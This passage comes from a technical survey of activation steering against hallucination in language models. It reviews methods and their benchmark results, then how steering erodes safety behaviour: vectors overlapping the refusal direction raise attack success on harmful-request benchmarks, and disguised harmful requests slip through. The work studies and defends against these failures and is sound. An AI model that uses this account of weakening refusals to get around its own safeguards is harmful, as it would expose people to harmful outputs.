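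This could reinforce an error. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has (0, 1) and the state is (4, 3). A then scores 4, B scores 3, and g is 0.64. The direction that raises g fastest is (0.6, −0.8), so a step of length 0.5 gives (4.3, 2.6). This widens A's lead from 1 to 1.7, whether or not A is the right token. The edit can still correct errors if the upper layers favour the right token only weakly and a later layer would otherwise favour a different token.

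Liu and colleagues tested USteer on everyday knowledge (CSQA), yes-or-no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA), and mathematics (GSM8K and AQuA):

| Test and number of questions | Llama-3.2-1B, before and after | Qwen-2.5-3B, before and after | Qwen-3-32B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA, 1,221 | 50.9%, 54.1% | 77.7%, 79.2% | 86.5%, 86.9% |
| StrategyQA, 229 | 58.5%, 63.3% | 68.6%, 70.7% | 78.6%, 79.0% |
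| GSM8K, 1,319 | 34.2%, 36.2% | 79.9%, 81.0% | 94.5%, 95.0% |
| AQuA, 254 | 37.8%, 39.4% | 54.7%, 55.1% | 77.2%, 77.2% |

All the changes are positive except one, which is zero. In the largest model, however, the total gain is 12 answers out of 3,023. The confidence intervals for the two smaller models extend about 2 to 7 points on either side, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is too wide for firm conclusions. When the Llama model sampled its words at random on CSQA, steering raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points at each of four temperatures. Repeating the runs reduces the uncertainty from sampling but not from the choice of questions.

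USteer's lead over other methods is small. Inference-time intervention did slightly better on CSQA in Llama and on AQuA in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. DoLa, which edits word probabilities, led on GSM8K in Llama. USteer added 0.3 milliseconds to Llama's 12.5 milliseconds per token, while inference-time intervention added almost 10. Since that method adds a constant shift, which should take almost no time, the tested version was probably inefficient.

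Liu and colleagues accept that steering toward confidence may reinforce a confident mistake, but the results by confidence level partly address this objection. In Llama, USteer gained 2.6 points over all the questions and 6.7 points over the quarter on which the model was least confident. The average gain for the other three quarters was therefore about 1.2 points, or some 28 answers out of 2,267, so the edit did no net damage to the more confident answers as a group. It could still have made many correct answers wrong, and caused a net loss among the most confident ones.

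In Llama, StrategyQA had the largest gain in percentage points, even though the score barely predicted right answers there (its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.52 in the top three layers). The gain on GSM8K was less than half as large, although the score was much more informative. This mismatch may be due to chance, since the StrategyQA gain is only 11 answers. If it isn't, the edit may help for some reason other than detecting likely errors. The team also tuned the edit's strength separately for each dataset, choosing 0.03 for AQuA and 0.3 for GSM8K in Llama, so a user with mixed questions might not get the same results.

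### Image description

When a model describes an image, the missing information may already be in the image's hidden states. Researchers can use steering to try to strengthen the image's influence or weaken the model's tendency to name objects that usually appear together.

*Activation Steering Decoding* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines steering with contrastive decoding. It uses a small calibration set to find the directions along which hallucinated content differs from other content in the hidden states. During generation, the method makes one prediction with the state steered away from hallucination and another with it steered toward hallucination, then uses the difference to choose the next word. The simplest version subtracts the second score from the first. If "dog" scores 3.0 in the first prediction and 2.5 in the second, while "frisbee" scores 3.2 and 4.0, the differences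 are 0.5 and −0.8. The method therefore favours "dog", even though "frisbee" scored higher in the first prediction.

Su and colleagues report that their method significantly reduces hallucination on several benchmarks while preserving performance on general visual tasks. It makes two predictions for each word, so it takes more computation than adding a single steering vector. Showing that the steering itself reduces hallucination would require comparing the method with ordinary contrastive decoding and with the same vector added in a single run.

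*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) changes the vector to suit the input. Yin, Chen and colleagues found that truthful vectors differ considerably between subjects, and that the attention heads most involved in truthfulness mostly differ from those most involved in visual perception. Their method stores truthful vectors for different kinds of question and selects the most relevant by similarity of meaning. It also computes vectors for visual perception, and applies both kinds to the heads where they have the most influence. Storing several vectors resembles FineSteer's use of several prototypes, but this method adds a separate correction for vision.

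For LLaVA-1.5, Yin and colleagues report a gain of 94.66 points on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, and a 20.2% reduction in hallucinations in captions. The maximum MME score is 2,800 on the full test and 800 on the four parts commonly used to measure hallucination, so the gain is at most 12% of the scale. The 20.2% reduction could mean a fifth fewer hallucinations or a fall of 20.2 percentage points. If half of a model's captions mentioned absent objects, the first would lower that share to about 40% and the second to about 30%. As with any caption score, interpreting the reduction also requires knowing the caption length and the share of real objects mentioned.

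After choosing a vector for each image, one must also decide which words to steer. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability of each word in an answer with and without the image. The image barely changed the probability of most words, but a few depended on it heavily. Averaging over all the words therefore dilutes the visual signal, much as averaging over an explanation diluted the answer in Fusion Steering. Steering every word equally also changed the probabilities of many words that didn't depend on the image.

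One method computes the vector from the words that depend most and least on the image, then steers more strongly where the predictions with and without the image diverge. The paper reports consistent reductions in hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five benchmarks. Measuring the divergence during generation requires an extra prediction without the image for each word, which RUDDER's single-run gate avoids.

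### Diffusion language models

At each step of filling in its masked text, a diffusion language model drafts the whole answer, although it settles on only some of the words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, use that draft to steer the next step. TraceSteer runs the prompt and the previous draft through the first 16 layers, and a trained network compares the result with the current hidden states to compute a shift for each token. A second small network sets the strength between 0 and 1, using the step number and the entropy of the previous predictions. The edit is

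h' = h + γ_t d_t

where d_t is the shift at step t and γ_t is its strength. At the first step there is no previous draft, so the method makes no edit.

The previous draft may be false, so it can't serve as a truthful target. The networks have to learn how to correct it, and for this they train on the best answers to 572 TruthfulQA questions, with a penalty for large shifts. These are the results on 122 held-out questions. The multiple-choice column shows how often the model ranked a true answer first:

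| Model and method | Truthful | Informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, no steering | 49.2% | 82.0% | 22.1% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 50.0% | 84.4% | 23.8% |
| TraceSteer with a fixed strength | 45.9% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
| TraceSteer | 57.4% | 89.3% | 43.4% |
| Dream-7B, no steering | 49.2% | 70.5% | 24.6% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 54.1% | 74.6% | 25.4% |
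| TraceSteer with a fixed strength | 47.6% | 74.7% | 28.7% |
| TraceSteer | 58.2% | 83.6% | 36.9% |

TraceSteer improved truthfulness without making the answers less informative, so the improvement did not come simply from the models declining to answer more often. But the gains were 10 and 11 more truthful answers, as judged by another language model, and a score near 50% on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points. LLaDA's gain of 26 correct answers on the multiple-choice questions is more convincing.

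Steering with a fixed strength lowered truthfulness below the unsteered score in both models. This supports varying the strength, although a different constant might have done better. The benefit of using the draft is less clear. Without it, the trained network still reached 41.0% on multiple choice in LLaDA, keeping most of the gain. In Dream it reached only 27.0%, compared with 36.9% for the full method.

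TraceSteer's networks add 269 million parameters to LLaDA, so the method is close to training an adapter, a small module attached to a fixed model. The tests don't compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 572 answers, which would be a natural alternative. Some of the other results are also hard to believe. On 122 questions from MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, LLaDA's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 95.1%. A few hundred training examples can't supply that much knowledge. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised the score to 85.2%, which suggests that the unsteered model lost many points because of the answer format. The rest of the rise may come from errors in the scoring or the data.

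### Gains and doubts

The gains in this table use different measures and different models, so their sizes can't be compared from row to row.

| Task and method | Reference used | Reported gain | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts, CASAL | Average states for known and unknown questions | Wrong answers to unknown PopQA questions fell from 74.4% to 23.4% | The model also gave fewer right answers to known questions |
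| False passages, steering toward memory | Average state without the passage minus the average with it | Llama's true answers on NQ-Swap rose from 33.7% to 56.8% | The vector can't tell which source is right, and many steered outputs were missing on other datasets |
| Long conversations, steering toward the prompt | The same difference, subtracted | Qwen's score on LoCoMo-Plus rose from 28.2% to 45.4% | Two of the other three models gained only 3 to 4 points |
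| Multi-step reasoning, USteer | Output vector of the token that the model already favours | Llama-3.2-1B gained 2.6 points over four tests | It can reinforce confident errors, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained only 12 answers |
| Image description, activation steering decoding | Directions of hallucination from a small calibration set | Less hallucination on several benchmarks | Contrastive decoding may account for part of the gain |
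| Image description, dynamic multimodal steering | Truthful vectors chosen by meaning, plus vectors for visual perception | 20.2% reduction in hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5's captions | The figure could be relative or in percentage points, and shorter captions can also lower the score |
| Diffusion models, TraceSteer | The model's previous draft, corrected by a network trained on true answers | LLaDA's truthfulness rose from 49.2% to 57.4% | The gain is 10 answers, on the benchmark that also supplied the training data |

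## Damage to other abilities and to safety behaviour

An edit that makes a model hallucinate less can also make it write worse, lose facts it had learned or comply with requests it used to refuse. This can happen because the steering vector overlaps with directions that control other behaviour, or because a large edit produces hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

### Overlapping directions

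Suppose the second number in a hidden state controls whether the model refuses a request, so the refusal direction is r = (0, 1). If the truthfulness vector is v = (4, −3), adding v to the hidden state also lowers the refusal number by 3. Removing the overlap with r from v first, as key-orthogonal projection does for attention, leaves (4, 0), which doesn't change the refusal number.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for several traits, including hallucination, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured each vector's cosine with a refusal direction and how steering changed *attack success*, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. In the setting with the clearest effect, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in how much attack success changed in five models,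 but only 2% in the smallest. Vectors that opposed the refusal direction made the models comply more, while one that aligned with it made them decline many more harmless requests.

Removing the overlap reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If a single direction caused most of the effect, the reduction would probably be larger. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies several directions, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed.

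### States the model rarely met in training

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate a model's preference for a behaviour from its ability to produce a usable answer. They compare the probabilities of two opposite answers to the same prompt. Suppose these are 0.30 and 0.10 without steering, and 0.09 and 0.01 with it. Steering has raised the preference from 3:1 to 9:1, but the combined probability of these two sensible answers has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10. In their experiments, preference rose with steering strength and then levelled off, while usefulness was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. They attribute the fall to steered hidden states leaving the region where the model's activations normally lie. Their curves fit the data well, but other kinds of damage could also grow with steering strength.

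*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered state almost surely matches no state that a prompt could produce. A model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many hidden states, and a shifted state is almost surely not one of them. This is true even of shifts too small to do harm, so the proof doesn't show that steered states are far enough from natural ones to cause damage. It does mean that a safety failure under steering is weak evidence that a prompt could cause the same failure.

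Steering through the region that the model's states naturally occupy, instead of along a straight line, might avoid some of this damage. Suppose the states for the days of the week lie on a circle. A straight path between two opposite days passes through the centre, which represents no day, while a path along the circle passes through the days in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along a fitted curve kept a model's answers closer to its natural behaviour on simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. Truthfulness has no obvious order like this, so it is unclear what curve an operator would fit.

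### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to fabricate. The extraction starts from a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that uses five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, producing 200 answers. The vector is the average hidden state over answers to the encouraging prompts minus the average over answers to the suppressing ones. Subtracting this vector during generation suppresses the trait.

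In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) measured the side effects of the hallucination vector. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it fabricate more. They had predicted this because new facts and fabrications both lie outside what the model learned before, so they look alike to it.

They then subtracted the vector during generation and, separately, tried *preventative steering*, which adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training text pushes a state's projection on the hallucination direction from 2 to 5. If the vector supplies the extra 3, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the projection returns to 2 once the vector is removed.

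The table shows the strength at which each method brought the hallucination score back to its original level. GPT-4.1-mini assigned the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Strength | Hallucination score | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | About 20 | About 6% |
| After training, no steering | 0 | Higher | 93% |
| Vector subtracted during generation | 2.0 | About 20 | 37% |
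| Vector added during training | 1.25 | About 20 | 79% |

Steering during generation lost about 560 of the 1,000 facts, four times as many as preventative steering. It also substantially lowered accuracy on MMLU, which preventative steering preserved. If the model represents new facts much as it represents invented ones, a vector that suppresses invented facts will suppress new facts too. The accuracy score doesn't distinguish questions the model declined from those it answered wrongly. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which probably increased the damage.

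Preventative steering requires training, so it gives up the main convenience of activation steering. It also affects models that have not become more prone to fabricate. When Chen and Arditi used it while training on ordinary medical data, it lowered the hallucination score from its usual level to about zero, with little change in MMLU. They did not measure whether the model also began to decline questions it could answer.

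Knowledge tests can miss a collapse in the coherence of a model's writing. Izawa and colleagues rebuilt the persona vectors in two models and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of the answers. Coherence collapsed at high steering strengths, and sooner when they steered toward a trait than when they suppressed it. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity did not predict the collapse either. The coherence rating also penalises hallucination, so for that trait it partly measures the same thing as the trait score.

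Their remedy is to steer only the three attention heads in one layer that contribute most to the persona vector there. This preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream. However, they describe these heads as controlling style with minimal effect on factual content, so the edit may change the model's style more than the accuracy of its answers.

### The November 2026 audit

Chen and Arditi did not test whether preventative steering affects refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, did so in three models. They trained each model on examples of sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching vector at one layer, and removed it before testing. These are the rates of attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after training on the hallucination examples:

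| Model | Strength 0 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination score stayed at 70% or above in all three models, so the vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength rose, and coherence did not fall, so an operator who checked only those two measures would have missed the change in refusals.

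Steering made these models safer, but it may only have undone damage from the training. Without steering, Llama's attack success rate was 61% after training on the hallucination examples and 8% after training on the sycophancy examples, so the hallucination data probably weakened refusals by itself. The audit doesn't report attack success rates for the original models, so we can't tell whether the steered models were safer than the originals.

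Results also differed between safety benchmarks. On XSTest, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe requests at steering strengths where almost none succeeded on HarmBench. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B ended at its starting score on HarmBench and improved on a second benchmark, but its compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

None of these safety results apply to steering during generation, for which Tang and colleagues measured only trait expression and coherence. They steered the original models rather than the trained ones. Steering lowered trait scores from between 4% and 34% to below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when they steered Llama against hallucination, where it fell to 40% at strength 3. Because the two methods started from different models, these scores don't show which suppresses hallucination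 better.

The audit's results also differ from those of Chen and Arditi, whose model returned to its original hallucination score at a strength of 1.25. At that strength, the audit's models still scored above 96%. Their earlier experiment added the vector at every layer and used different training data, either of which could explain the difference.

### Truthfulness against refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, did test safety during generation. They trained a small adapter to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, restricting it so that it learned a single direction. They then steered the model the opposite way. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests, and their columns show attack success:

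| Strength away from hallucination | AdvBench | StrongReject | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 68.7% | 61.3% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

Refusals mostly persisted at strengths up to 2, but accuracy had risen by only 1.2 points at that strength. Every larger accuracy gain came with a severe loss of refusals. The table has no random direction for comparison, so part of that loss may come from the size of the edit rather than its direction. Inference-time intervention also raised both accuracy and attack success in this model, so the trade-off between accuracy and refusals is not unique to the adapter's direction.

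Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the conflict to attention heads that support both hallucination and refusal. When they disabled the heads that ranked highest on both, the model complied with more harmful requests. We would expect the same result from disabling any heads that support refusal. The two behaviours may still be separable, because a head outputs a vector and could carry the two signals along different directions.

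Mahmoud and colleagues' remedy relies on such a separation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many rarely active features, to find refusal features in the shared heads. They then trained the model on everyday reasoning questions and removed the part of each update that lay along those features. Attack success on AdvBench was 0.6%, compared with 2.9% for ordinary adapter training, and average accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 76.4%. When they added one harmful example for every ten in the training data, attack success was 4.0% with the protection and 55.2% without it. The remedy worked well for fine-tuning, but they did not test it on edits made during generation. In the closest test of that, Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the overlap, which helped much less.

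Steering against hallucination can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to truth. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods in three models on 18 datasets. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination shifted political views by between 28% to the left and 25% to the right, but reasoning hardly changed. In Gemma-2-2B, four of the five methods increased hallucination on average.

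One remedy for side effects is a filter that rejects any combination of steering layer and strength that changes next-token probabilities too much on harmless prompts. Removing this filter often more than doubled the side effects. Another remedy is a hard gate like the one in CAST. For hallucination, the gate was typically the most effective setting and added only minor side effects on average. But even with the gate, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting its context made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

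### Irrelevant passages and disguised requests

An edit can also pass the usual tests and fail on inputs unlike its calibration examples. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, looked for this in four models. They steered each one to follow passages that contradicted its memory, using the altered passages in NQ-Swap. They then checked whether it could still answer from memory, both with no passage and with a passage on the same topic that didn't answer the question. For example, they asked who won a college basketball championship in 1994 and supplied a passage about the 1996 winner. These are the results before and after steering with a difference of averages:

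| Model | Follows the altered passage | Right with no passage | Right with an irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35%, 52% | 49%, 48% | 46%, 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55%, 80% | 42%, 40% | 25%, 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52%, 62% | 32%, 27% | 22%, 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55%, 69% | 18%, 20% | 14%, 1% |

The models learned to use whatever passage they received. All five steering methods in the study lost 10 to 25 points when the passages were irrelevant, while general knowledge and mathematics were mostly preserved. Goyal and Daumé had already tried to prevent such damage by including questions without passages in the calibration set. This may have protected answers when there was no passage, but the set contained no examples in which the model should ignore a passage. A method that removes the overlap between the target direction and the behaviour to be preserved still lost 10 to 22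 points.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar weakness when they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B still refused most requests that were plainly harmful, but its rate of safe responses to disguised harmful requests fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%. The hidden states for disguised requests lay close to those for harmless ones, so steering toward compliance affected both. Adding disguised requests to the calibration set might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new disguises.

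*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) proposes weakening the edit on unfamiliar prompts. The method scores how unusual a prompt's hidden state is and ranks that score against the scores of familiar prompts. Steering keeps its full strength up to a chosen percentile, then weakens steadily and stops when the prompt is more unusual than every familiar one. With a cutoff at the 90th percentile, a prompt at the 95th would get half the strength. The method could still miss an irrelevant passage, since the passage may look ordinary.

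### Tests before deployment

Operators should run these tests with and without the edit, at the strength they plan to use and with any gate in place. They should decide beforehand how much loss to accept, as they should for general ability.

| Test | What to run | Why other tests may miss the damage |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and open questions about recently learned facts | The model of Chen and Arditi returned to its original hallucination score but lost most of its new facts |
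| Fluency | Long open answers, rated for coherence and checked for early endings | Izawa and colleagues saw text disintegrate while MMLU barely moved |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Several benchmarks, with both plain and disguised requests | The benchmarks that Tang and colleagues used sometimes moved in opposite directions |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and ordinary questions that the model answered correctly before | A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for refusing harmful requests |
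| Unfamiliar inputs | Irrelevant passages, new subjects, other languages and long conversations | The models of Goyal and Daumé did well without a passage and badly with an irrelevant one |
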